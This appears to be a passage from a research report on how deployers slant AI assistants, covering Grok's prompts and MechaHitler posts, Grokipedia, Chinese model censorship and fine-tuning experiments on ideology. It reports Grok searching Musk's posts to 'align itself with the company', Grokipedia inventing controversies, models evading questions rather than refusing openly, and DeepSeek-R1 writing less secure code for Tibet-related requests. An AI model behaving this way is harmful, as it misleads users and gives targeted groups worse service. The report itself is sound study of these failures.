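Willison also found that the sentence about offending people does not appear in xAI's published prompt history, although the company had promised two months earlier to make every change public. xAI's claim of a separate code update could explain why the sentence is missing, but it would also mean that the published prompt was incomplete. Outsiders have to rely on xAI's account of what the rest contained.

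Musk gave explanations that fit badly with xAI's claim that the underlying model was not at fault. On 9 July he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Three days later, in a post quoted by Maginative (2025), he said he had spent several hours on the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level" (the foundation model is the large pretrained model the assistant is built on). These causes can work together, because an instruction to imitate users is far more dangerous if the model has learned from a lot of antisemitic text and its post-training doesn't stop it from producing more.

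xAI later gave another explanation involving web searches, which is easy to confuse with the first. Grok 4, a newer model released on 9 July, has no surname. When users asked for one, it searched the web, found the viral jokes about its predecessor and answered "MechaHitler". That explains why the name came back in Grok 4, but not why the older model had used it in the first place.

Asking a chatbot why its answers changed does not help identify the cause. In May, Grok's replies to users included the claim that "some rogue employee" had altered its prompt, but a model can produce that sentence from the news without any access to what happened inside the company. Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* reports a similar case. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler noticed that Grok 3 had begun to promote fringe claims about the climate.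 When a reporter asked Grok about this, its answer was that xAI's efforts to make it politically neutral were the cause. The change may well be a side effect of those efforts, but Grok's explanation is not evidence that it is.

To determine the cause, someone would have to run the July version of the model on the same threads, adding and removing one instruction at a time. Outsiders can't do this because they never had the full prompt, and *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that Grok 3 is no longer available to query. The most likely cause seems to be a combination of old instructions, hostile users and weak safeguards, though the published line may have contributed. This explanation is no more reassuring for a deployer than the popular story, because a deployer could test a new line, find it harmless, and then see it cause problems when combined with an instruction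 that a different team had added.

### The New York Times' test

*The New York Times* tested Grok's prompts more systematically. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. They used Grok's API, the interface that lets other software use the model, and supplied the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. Swapping the prompts let them see how much the wording affected Grok's answers.

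The Decoder reports that under the 11 July prompt, Grok's answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right. The shift was strongest on government and the economy. heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* reports that Grok still leaned left on social questions such as abortion and discrimination, and that its answers to these had moved further left over the period. xAI's first fix after the MechaHitler posts moved the answers sharply left, and another update within days moved them back to the right.

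xAI had not asked for conservative economics and progressive social views. It had written general lines about the media and political correctness, and the model turned them into different shifts on different subjects. The test doesn't explain why. One possibility is that the model had learned its positions on social questions more firmly, so that a general instruction was too weak to reverse them. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the *Times* that Grok is "not that easy to control" and that it criticises Musk every day, as quoted in eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers*.

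At least one answer also became less accurate, so the slant went beyond tone and emphasis. The reporters asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". With the prompt of 6 July, it answered that the left "has been associated with more violent incidents", which contradicts the record as NPR describes it. Grok made this claim even though the July prompt required claims to be "well substantiated". One question isn't enough to tell how often such errors occurred.

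The reporters also tested a version for businesses, "Unprompted Grok", which runs without the editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that xAI's prompts, rather than the model's training, produced most of Grok's rightward slant on X at that time.

"Unprompted" may be too strong a word, though. The prompts xAI had published by November 2025 include a prefix that the company inserts when customers use Grok through the API, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). The test also left out the conversations on X that surround the bot's public replies, so it is better evidence of what the prompts do than of what users on X read.

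### A slant that nobody wrote

Soon after Grok 4 came out, Willison asked it whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians and told it to answer in one word. Before replying, Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. The query, visible in its log of intermediate reasoning, began "from:elonmusk". Other users saw Grok do the same when they asked about abortion and immigration. A question about the best type of mango did not trigger such a search, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

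In AFP's own tests, Grok referred to Musk on some questions but not on most. When asked whom it supported for mayor of New York, Grok looked at polls first and then at Musk's posts. It then wrote that Democratic candidate Zohran Mamdani's plan for a $30 minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision".

The published prompt contained no instruction to do this, and for contentious topics it called for sources representing all sides. Willison's explanation was that the model had information that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and inferred whose opinion should count. xAI largely confirmed this in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. The company said that when users asked "What do you think?", the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and so searched for what xAI or Musk had said "to align itself with the company". When users asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom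 Grok supported, they got a longer answer with arguments for both sides.

xAI first added a note to the prompt that Grok should not take its preferences from its developers' public statements, and said that a fix to the model itself was on the way. On 15 July it added the line requiring "independent analysis". For questions about Grok's own identity or preferences, it also told the model to distrust outside sources and avoid searching.

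A deployer can end up with a slant that it never wrote into its prompt. If a model can infer who runs it and what that person believes, it may treat those beliefs as guidance. A newspaper with well-known politics might get the same effect by naming itself in the system prompt, although the Grok episode doesn't show how common this is in other models. Outsiders also can't rule out that something in xAI's training encouraged the habit. An auditor who read only the prompt would have found a request for balance, and someone who saw only the one-word answer would not have known where it came from. Users discovered the slant by reading the search log.

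### Grok in 2026

xAI has since made Grok's politics a selling point. In March 2026 it promoted Grok 4.20 as "the only non-woke AI in existence", as Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, reported. Musk's example was a question about whether America is on stolen land. Grok answered no, while ChatGPT and Claude answered yes and Gemini called the matter complex.

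Broader tests give more mixed results. *The Washington Post* put political questions to six models in June 2026. Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any of the others, but 40% of its answers contained only left-leaning arguments, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. On trans rights it gave only right-leaning arguments, which matches Musk's stated position. The Decoder suspects deliberate intervention on that topic. That is plausible, but the episode with Musk's posts suggests another possible explanation.

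*Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* ran the same conversations with Grok 3 in February 2026 and Grok 4.3 in July, and found that the newer model gave different answers on abortion and was more willing to answer conservatives. The audit could not determine whether xAI intended the change or it was a side effect of other training decisions. If the analysis had counted refusals as neutral answers, averaging would have hidden the change.

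The largest tilt appeared shortly before the November 2026 midterm elections. The company Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University used the API to ask two models to pick a candidate in each of nearly 500 races, and required a single name. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). The consumer apps refused to choose, and OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect ordinary use, but Parikh got similar recommendations from the apps with simple prompts.

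The researchers then repeated 30 of the races with web search switched off. GPT still chose the Democrat 24 times. Grok refused to choose in 27 races and picked the Democrat in the other three. Its Republican choices evidently depended on what it looked up. With search on, 39% of its answers had cited a conservative Christian voter guide.

It is less clear what directs those searches. The researchers noticed that a request to Grok's API carried about 1,240 extra tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. That is enough for several hundred words of instructions, and customers could neither see nor remove them. The extra tokens may just be a later version of the prefix that xAI had already published in 2025. If they do contain political guidance, a customer who builds a product on Grok could pass on xAI's slant without adding any political instructions of their own.

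## Slanting by selection and omission

A deployer can also slant an assistant without telling it which side to take, by choosing the documents it reads, the existing text it rewrites and the questions it declines to answer. Every sentence the assistant writes may still be true. Sinclair's stations similarly changed their coverage largely by running different stories. Two large deployed examples are Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that xAI's Grok model writes, and the assistants that Chinese companies offer under state censorship.

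### What Grokipedia copies and what it rewrites

Musk launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he accuses of left-wing bias. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded nearly all of it within three days and compared each article with the Wikipedia article of the same title. They split both texts into 250-token passages and scored how similar the passages were in meaning, with 1 as a perfect match. Triedman does contract work for Wikimedia Enterprise, which is linked to Wikipedia, but did the study independently.

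About 56% of the articles had a footer acknowledging that Grok had adapted them from Wikipedia. These articles scored 0.90 on average, and the rest scored 0.77. Some articles without the footer were also copies. For example, an entry on an Indian power station repeated Wikipedia's error "Commissioned on 1996".

Grok rewrote controversial articles much more often. Grokipedia had entries on 2,056 of the topics that Wikipedia's editors list as controversial. Of these entries, 93% lacked the footer, compared with 44% of all articles, and their average similarity to Wikipedia was 0.73, compared with 0.82 for other articles. Wikipedia's passage on media bias in the United States covered the history from the partisan newspapers of the 18th century to the internet, while Grokipedia's passage defined the subject as the "empirically observed left-liberal slant" of major news outlets.

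Factors other than politics also predicted rewriting. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *Wikipedia and Grokipedia*, modelled the chance that Grok would rewrite a page from its readership, number of references and recent editing, and found that the number of references was the strongest predictor. Pages where Wikipedia's editors had recently undone each other's changes were also more likely to be rewritten, while popular pages were more often copied directly. The study also mapped which people and groups act on which others in each article. These maps were largely the same in both encyclopedias, so Grok mostly changed how the story was told.

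### Where the rewritten articles get their facts

Wikipedia's editors also maintain a list of about 880 frequently discussed sources, with ratings such as "generally reliable", "generally unreliable" and "blacklisted". Triedman and Mantzarlis used this list to compare the two encyclopedias' citations.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
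| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to "blacklisted" sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles with at least one "blacklisted" source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for articles without the Wikipedia footer | 0.9% | 11.7% |

Of Grokipedia's controversial articles, 21.7% cited a blacklisted source. The per-article figures overstate the difference because Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources in total, and a longer list is more likely to include an unreliable one. But the share of citations that were to unreliable sources, which doesn't depend on the length of the list, also nearly doubled.

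The list reflects the judgement of the editors Musk accuses of bias, so Triedman and Mantzarlis repeated the comparison with scores that combine several expert ratings of news sites. Sites in the upper part of that scale received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. The lowest-rated sites received only 0.03% of Grokipedia's citations, but that was three times their share of Wikipedia's. These sites include the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront, which Grokipedia cited 42 times and Wikipedia never cited. Neither set of ratings covers most of the sites that the two encyclopedias cite.

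Some of Grokipedia's sources were Grok's own conversations. Its article on the former Belgian prime minister Guy Verhofstadt cited a chat on X in which a user had asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to Grok conversations. A user could therefore prompt Grok to make a claim and later find it in Grokipedia with a citation.

Poor sources are not necessarily right-wing. To measure political direction, Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025) compared 17,790 pairs of articles in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, a study that *PNAS* published in 2026. They used a public dataset to score the political leaning of each news outlet an article cited, averaged the scores, and subtracted Wikipedia's average from Grokipedia's. The sources shifted to the right in articles where Grokipedia diverged from Wikipedia, although they still leaned left overall. They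 barely shifted in the other articles. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026) reports that the more heavily rewritten articles made up 66% of the sample. That share is probably higher than in the encyclopedia as a whole, since the sample came from Wikipedia's most-edited pages.

The largest rightward shifts in sources were in articles on religion, history, languages and business, even though articles on politics were among the most heavily rewritten. Whether that counts as spillover depends on which subjects xAI meant to change, and xAI has not published the instructions behind the articles. Musk's complaint was about Wikipedia in general, so he may have wanted a slant in history articles too.

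### Republican and Democratic biographies

Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, asked whether Grokipedia favours one party. They compared American politicians' biographies in the two encyclopedias in February 2026 and again in November, five days after the midterm elections. A classifier, a model trained to sort political text, read each sentence and estimated the probability that its author supports conservatives and the probability that its author supports liberals. From these they calculated:

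lean = average P(author supports conservatives) − average P(author supports liberals)

lean shift = Grokipedia's lean − Wikipedia's lean

In February, 89% of the 572 Republican biographies had shifted to the right, by an average of 0.126. The 590 Democratic biographies had shifted by an average of 0.001, and 53% of them had moved right. Across all 98,013 biographies that Koch and Posztos could match, including those of people outside politics, the average was 0.002. The November results for the same politicians were almost identical.

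Grokipedia's Democratic biographies sound more political than Wikipedia's, but in both directions, so the changes cancel out in the average. The probability of a conservative author rose by 0.044 and that of a liberal author by 0.043. In Republican biographies, the probability of a conservative author rose by 0.129 and that of a liberal author by only 0.002.

Koch and Posztos then compared lean with how politicians vote. For 1,022 current and former members of Congress they used DW-NOMINATE, a score calculated from roll-call votes that runs from about −1 for the most liberal to +1 for the most conservative. Lean rose with this score in both encyclopedias, but the slope was 0.437 in Grokipedia and 0.210 in Wikipedia, a ratio of 2.08. Subtracting one line from the other gives:

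lean shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × (voting score)

A conservative at +0.5 therefore moves right by about 0.18, and a liberal at −0.5 moves left by about 0.05. The shift is zero at a score of about −0.3, and Democrats fall on both sides of that point, so their average hardly moves.

Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates politicians' ideology instead of favouring a party, perhaps because the model writes about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. The equation only partly supports this. If Grokipedia only exaggerated ideology, a politician in the middle of the scale wouldn't move, but in the equation that politician moves right by 0.067.

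They found no sign that Grokipedia gives special treatment to candidates whom Musk backed. The average shift was 0.172 for 27 Republicans in races where his political action committee had spent at least $100,000, and 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without his money. Chance could easily explain this difference. With so few candidates, the test could have missed a small extra shift, but it rules out one larger than about half the shift other Republicans already receive.

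The main weakness, which Koch and Posztos acknowledge, is that the classifier cannot distinguish an author who takes a side from one who describes someone else doing so. In their opening example, Wikipedia reports that Ohio's governor, Mike DeWine, signed a law against abortion after a heartbeat is detectable. Grokipedia adds that he is "a longstanding pro-life advocate", and the classifier's probability of a conservative author rises from almost 0 to almost 1. Koch and Posztos see this as framing, since "pro-life" is the term his side prefers. But the phrase also describes DeWine's position. Grokipedia's slope would also be steeper if it took no side but spent more of each biography on what politicians believe. The ratio stayed near 2 among the pairs of articles closest in length, so extra length alone does not explain the steeper slope. People would have to label individual sentences to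 determine whether Grokipedia is taking sides or describing politicians' beliefs more often.

Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, tried to measure side-taking more directly. They gave four AI models a definition of neutrality and the Grokipedia and Wikipedia biographies of 1,394 members of governments around the world, and asked them to rate each article's bias for or against its subject on a scale from −2 to 2. The models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased. All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less neutral. Grok's ratings of the two differed least, with an average bias of 0.42 for Grokipedia and 0.38 for Wikipedia, whereas Claude's averages were 0.95 and 0.71.

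The direction of the bias depended on the politician's party. Grokipedia's articles were more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favourable to those from parties that support gay rights, while Wikipedia's were slightly more favourable to the latter. A party's ideology explained 22% of the variation in the ratings for Grokipedia and 6% for Wikipedia. The definition of neutrality came from Wikipedia's policy, which might have favoured Wikipedia. When Vlahos and colleagues repeated the ratings for 100 pairs without that definition, 86% stayed the same. They did not compare the ratings with those of human readers, and the judges disagreed widely about how much bias there was.

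The two studies agree about politicians on the right but not about those on the left. Koch and Posztos found that Grokipedia writes about left-wing politicians in a more liberal voice. The results may differ because one sample is American and the other is international. The studies also measure different things, and an article can sound as though a liberal wrote it while still dwelling on its subject's scandals.

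### Errors in the political parts

In *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*, the *New York Times* reporter Charlie Savage (2026) found that Grokipedia's basic account of his life was accurate and more detailed than Wikipedia's, but that its section on controversies was inaccurate. According to that section, a *National Review* writer had criticised his coverage of a criminal case in 2020, but neither the supposed article by Savage nor the criticism of it existed. Savage had in fact criticised the *National Review* writer, who admitted the main error. The entry also reversed who had criticised whom in a second dispute, with the *Washington Examiner*.

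Savage thinks Grok has to include conservative criticism of its subjects and invents some when it cannot find enough. If he is right, requiring an assistant to include certain kinds of material can lead it to make false claims when too little of that material exists. This example is a single biography, however, and Grokipedia also contains errors unrelated to politics. PolitiFact found that its entry on the singer Feist gave a 2021 date for her father's death and cited a 2017 ranking of Canadian indie songs as the source.

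Larger checks have found few outright falsehoods. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) extracted up to ten claims from each of 1,000 Grokipedia articles and had a model compare them with Wikipedia. The model judged 1.8% of the claims false, compared with 0.8% in Saeed and Razniewski's own encyclopedia, which they had generated from another company's model without web search. The two encyclopedias differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to Grokipedia's slant.

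In a second experiment in the same paper, which isolates the slant better, Saeed and Razniewski had three models write articles as a neutral, a left-leaning or a conservative author. In articles on Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, the left-leaning versions used words such as "exploitation" and "plunder" 5.6 more times per 1,000 words than the conservative ones, which wrote more about development. The political differences disappeared in articles on ancient Babylon. The share of checkable claims that were true differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between any two personas given the same model and topic.

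That looks like a contained slant, but on average only about 1% to 6% of the checkable claims were false, so a gap of 3.6 points could still be a large increase in errors. The method also checks only what an article includes, so it cannot detect a misleading omission.

Readers could get errors in Grokipedia corrected by suggesting changes for Grok to review, but invented events were hard to disprove. In Savage's follow-up, *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (2026), a volunteer submitted Savage's blog post as evidence, and Grok rejected it as self-published and too vague. No independent source existed to confirm that the imaginary article was never written. A second attempt worked because it included a Justice Department press release showing that the plea agreement Savage had supposedly misquoted did not yet exist. Savage then made further suggestions himself and eventually got Grok to fix or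 delete most of the false claims.

That route has since closed. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found that the system had approved 76.5% of factual edits before 24 April, but no article they checked had changed since, and 13,002 suggestions were waiting. An analysis from March found that other AI systems, mostly ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times. A deployer whose assistant searches the web can therefore pass on Grokipedia's slant without choosing to.

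### What Chinese models decline to answer

In China the state decides which subjects are off limits, and deployers have to comply. A company must register a generative AI service with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launching it to the public. Companies had registered 611 services by November 2025, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, by the think tank CEIAS.

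Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere. The Chinese models refused far more often, and when they answered, their replies were shorter and more often inaccurate. CEIAS puts the refusal rates at 30–60% for Chinese models and 0–3% for Western ones. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the language of the question mattered less than the model's origin.

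The differences shrank on less sensitive questions, which points to censorship of particular topics. If Chinese models were weaker or more cautious in general, they should have done worse on those questions too. Pan and Xu caution that their study does not prove that regulation caused the refusals. They wrote the questions in June 2023, so the study misses topics that have become sensitive since.

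Other tests also suggest that the restrictions are narrow. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about figures from other regions. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which measures whether models will help with campaigns to manipulate opinion, tested 19 models on 50 factual claims critical of China, such as that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Ten models treated these much like any other political claim. The two Chinese developers' models resisted them more, and this had made those models look safer on the main test than they were. Claude Opus 5 accepted more of the claims about China (83%) than of harmless political ones (70%).

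This slant covers fewer topics than Grokipedia's, partly because some of the censorship happens outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on 646 sensitive topics, describes requests that returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". A filter like this can block a question about Tiananmen without changing the parameters the model uses to answer a question about algebra. But models also write their own refusals, which must come from training or instructions. Not all of these are censorship. In some of the refusals in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, for example, the model said it did not know the politician it was asked about.

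An open refusal is also fairly honest. The user learns nothing about Tiananmen but can see that something is missing. An evasive answer is worse, because the user may take it for a full one. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), a study of four Chinese models, found that when the models did not comply in English, they usually refused openly. In Chinese, 23% of their answers to political requests evaded the request without openly refusing, compared with 2% in English. Counting only open refusals would therefore make the models look most forthcoming in Chinese, the language in which they withhold the most information.

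The limits of what a model censors are also blurry. In the same study, the models were especially sensitive to collective action, but they could also refuse requests that had nothing to do with organising people. A deployer that trains a model to avoid a type of content doesn't fully control which requests the model will treat as that type.

### Does the censorship spread?

Some of the slant in Chinese-language answers comes from training data rather than from the deployer. *State media control influences large language models* (2026) traces it to state media in that data, and finds that commercial models answer more positively about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reports the same of two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus. A government that controls what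 newspapers print can thus influence models it does not regulate. A fair test of a Chinese deployer's own slant should therefore compare its model with foreign ones in the same language, as Pan and Xu did.

The most troubling report of spillover concerns computer code. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious security flaws in 19% of cases when requests contained no politically sensitive terms, and in 27% when the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. A system's location should not affect how securely a model writes its code. CrowdStrike tested the downloadable model, so a filter on DeepSeek's servers cannot be the cause.

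If the result holds, mentioning a sensitive subject can spread the slant to unrelated tasks. A Tibetan organisation could receive worse software than a customer elsewhere without being able to tell, which is a greater harm than a refusal to discuss Tibet. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained the model to do this on purpose. It suggested that the model had learned negative associations with certain words when it was trained to follow the state's line, and that these associations affected the code it wrote. That is a guess, since the text the model originally learned from could have created the same associations. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to train copies of one model with and without the political examples, then test both on subjects that don't appear in those examples.

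## How far a trained slant spreads

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, ran a version of that experiment with American politics instead of Chinese censorship. They fine-tuned copies of one model on left-leaning, right-leaning or balanced answers to the same economics questions, then asked each copy about criminal justice, health, relationships and food. Both slants spread far beyond economics, and some copies endorsed extreme views that were not in their training examples.

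### Two hundred economics answers

The researchers started with 200 technical questions, such as what determines the best tax base for raising revenue. They had another company's model, Claude Opus 4, write all three versions of each answer in one go, so that the versions would differ mainly in stance. They defined each side by a school of economics. Right-leaning answers stressed government failure, efficiency and incentives, while left-leaning answers stressed market failure, bargaining power and the distribution of income. The instructions required dry academic prose and banned political parties, politicians, culture-war subjects and moral language about fairness or freedom.

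On the tax question, the right-leaning answer is to tax consumption, because taxes on capital discourage investment and drive profits elsewhere. The left-leaning answer is to tax capital income and wealth, because the rich hold most of both. The balanced answer weighs efficiency, fairness and the cost of administration. An economist could defend any of the three, but the first two are selective, like the earlier one-sided minimum-wage answers.

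The researchers checked whether every answer was accurate and stayed on topic, and the data passed OpenAI's automated screening. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, on four passes through the examples. Each example contained only a question and an answer, so the model was not trained on the description of the school behind it.

Few companies would train an assistant on academic economics, so the researchers also created data resembling what a business might use. One set had 62 finance questions, such as whether to pay for an acquisition with bonds or a bank loan, again with right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers. Another had about 50 answers from a human-resources consultant who looks for structural causes of workplace problems. When a manager proposes requiring five days a week in the office, the consultant warns that this would fall hardest on caregivers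 and disabled employees. The human-resources set has no right-leaning counterpart, so only the finance answers allow a fair comparison of left and right.

### Breadth and amplification

To measure the spread, the researchers had GPT-4.1 score the political lean of each answer from 0 (strongly right) to 1 (strongly left). For every test question they calculated:

shift = average score after fine-tuning − average score before fine-tuning

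On criminal justice, the original model's answers averaged about 0.65. After right-leaning training they averaged about 0.34, a shift of −0.31, where negative means a move to the right. *Breadth* is the range of subjects outside the training data on which the average shift differs from zero by more than chance would explain.

The second measure compares training with few-shot prompting, in which the original model sees five of the training examples in its system prompt and its parameters stay the same:

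amplification = shift from fine-tuning − shift from few-shot prompting

On the environment, right-leaning training produced a shift of −0.22, twice the −0.11 produced by right-leaning examples in the prompt. The amplification, which is the difference between the two, was −0.11.

### Results for both sides

Across subjects outside economics, the average shift was −0.186 for right-leaning training and +0.168 for left-leaning training. The finance answers had 73% as much effect for right-leaning training (−0.135) and 78% as much for left-leaning training (+0.131). The human-resources answers had 90% as much effect for left-leaning training (+0.152), although a manager reading them might not have thought they were political.

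| Subject | Right: trained | Right: examples in prompt | Left: trained | Left: examples in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.31 | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.19 |
| Non-Western politics | −0.23 | +0.02 | +0.21 | +0.13 |
| Environment | −0.22 | −0.11 | +0.19 | +0.15 |
| Science and technology | −0.21 | −0.04 | +0.20 | +0.14 |
| Moral questions | −0.17 | 0.00 | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| History before 1900 | −0.22 | +0.01 | +0.22 | +0.12 |
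| Health | −0.18 | +0.02 | +0.24 | +0.19 |
| Education | −0.25 | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.17 |
| Relationships | −0.15 | −0.04 | +0.14 | +0.13 |
| Cultural taste | −0.11 | −0.04 | +0.21 | +0.15 |

The slant also spread to answers about everyday consumer choices, which moved by −0.18 after right-leaning training and +0.16 after left-leaning training. Control questions about hobbies, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, moved by only −0.02 and +0.05, so fine-tuning did not push every answer in one direction.

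One result suggests that part of the spread is word association. Graham and colleagues asked the models questions unrelated to politics, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road or stir a pot. The original model chose options such as "right", "clockwise" and "starboard" 47% of the time. The figure rose to 54% after training on right-leaning economics and fell to 42% after training on left-leaning economics.

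Since GPT-4.1 was grading copies of itself, the researchers repeated the scoring with three other models. All three sets of scores agreed almost entirely on which subjects had moved and in which direction, but differed on how far. Over the ten subjects in the table, the average shifts were −0.14 and +0.24 with GPT-4o as the grader, and −0.21 and +0.15 with Claude Sonnet 5. These data therefore don't show which side's slant spreads further.

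A test without a judge gave a similar result. The models had to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option in 159 pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. The original model chose the left-leaning option 70% of the time. The share was 42% after right-leaning training and 86% after left-leaning training.

### The balanced answers also moved the model

Training on the balanced economics answers moved the model slightly to the right, by about 0.05 over the same ten subjects. The effect was larger on the Political Compass, a questionnaire whose economic scale runs from −10 (left) to +10 (right). The original model scored −8.38 and the balanced version scored −3.50, further right than the version trained on right-leaning answers, which scored −4.00.

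Graham and colleagues suggest that models like GPT-4.1 associate even balanced economics with right-leaning views. The original model was left of the midpoint on most of their measures, so balanced training may also have pulled it towards the centre. Either way, training on economics causes some of the rightward shift even without a conservative slant.

The choice of baseline affects how the two sides compare. Relative to the original model, the average shifts over the ten subjects are about 0.20 in both directions. Relative to the balanced version, they are about −0.15 for the right and +0.25 for the left. A deployer needs the second comparison to separate the effect of its slant from the effect of any fine-tuning on the subject.

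### Extreme answers

The researchers also wrote 85 questions meant to draw out extreme right-wing views and 85 meant to draw out extreme left-wing ones. A judge scored each answer from 0 (firm pushback) to 1 (full endorsement).

| Training data | Right-wing extremity | Left-wing extremity |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 |
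| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Right-leaning finance | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Left-leaning finance | 0.13 | 0.30 |
| Human resources | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Accurate food-safety advice | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Both left-leaning and right-leaning training produced some very bad answers. Models with right-leaning training presented discredited claims about race and intelligence as findings, and one lent credence to a notorious antisemitic forgery. The model with left-leaning economics argued that serious redistribution usually requires violence or the threat of it. The human-resources model endorsed disruptive "direct action" against fascists. Some of these answers were replies to leading questions, but the model trained on right-leaning economics blamed racial disparities on skills and preferences when simply asked what it thought of Black people.

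The average scores are less alarming than the quotations. Under the judge's instructions, an answer that only deflected the question or refused without explanation scored about 0.5, so an average of 0.28 could come from a model that usually declined and occasionally said something dreadful.

These extremity scores are also a poor measure of ideology. The model trained on right-leaning economics scored slightly higher for left-wing extremity than for right-wing extremity, and balanced economics raised right-wing extremity just as much as right-leaning economics did. Training seems to have weakened the model's resistance to extreme premises in general, as well as tilting it to one side. Fine-tuning on food-safety answers had a smaller effect, raising both scores only to 0.15.

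A rerun of the right-wing questions, with five answers to each instead of three, separates the two effects better. The model trained on right-leaning economics scored 0.40, compared with 0.29 for balanced economics, 0.12 for left-leaning economics and 0.14 for the original model. The conservative content therefore raised the score beyond what balanced economics did. The researchers did not rerun the left-wing questions, so the same comparison is not available for the left.

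Text written by people had similar effects. The researchers trained one model on 147 questions and answers from the Tax Foundation, the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute, and another on 92 from the Economic Policy Institute and the Center for American Progress. The average shifts were −0.07 and +0.11. The share of strongly extreme answers rose from 0.4% to 24.7% with the right-leaning think tanks and 5.1% with the left-leaning ones. The difference between the sides is hard to interpret because the two sets differ in size and subject. The left-leaning set, for instance, covers guns and immigration as well as economics.

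The most surprising spread came from training on 100 short answers about music, none of which mentions politics. In one version the speaker prefers country and wants children to hear songs without "filthy" lyrics, and in the other the speaker prefers hip-hop, pop and indie. The model trained on the country version scored 0.65 for right-wing extremity, the highest of any set. On the Wahl-O-Mat, a German government tool that matches voters to parties, the original model agreed most with the Greens, the country model with the far-right AfD (89%), and the hip-hop model with the socialist Die Linke (92%).

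### Medicine and arithmetic

Unlike the research on newspapers, these experiments can test whether a political slant affects medical answers. Graham and colleagues gave each model 40 messages from users with dangerous beliefs or plans, such as stopping insulin, and scored how firmly it corrected them on a scale from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.74.

Academic economics did no damage, since the right-leaning and left-leaning versions both scored 0.82. The finance scores varied more, from 0.73 for the left-leaning version to 0.67 for the balanced one and 0.51 for the right-leaning one. With only 40 messages and one training run for each set, the 0.51 is a warning sign but doesn't establish that conservative finance answers do damage.

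Tone alone could weaken the corrections. When the researchers trained the model on accurate food-safety advice that they had rewritten in the voice of a wellness magazine, the score fell to 0.58. It fell to 0.59 after training on sales copy for food supplements, in which every claim had research behind it but the writer had picked the claims to sell a product. Training on outright pseudoscience about food lowered it to 0.10.

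Only the pseudoscience training affected arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the original model scored 94.6%. The pseudoscience model scored 16.2 percentage points lower, while all the other models stayed within one point of the original. A deployer that checks only whether its fine-tuned assistant still solves problems would therefore find nothing wrong with those other models.

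### Prompting spreads less on one side

A deployer might try to avoid the spread by putting a few slanted examples in the system prompt instead of training on them. This shifts answers on the intended subject nearly as much as training does. On new economics questions, five right-leaning examples shifted answers by −0.21, compared with −0.26 from training. Left-leaning examples shifted them by +0.17, compared with +0.24 from training.

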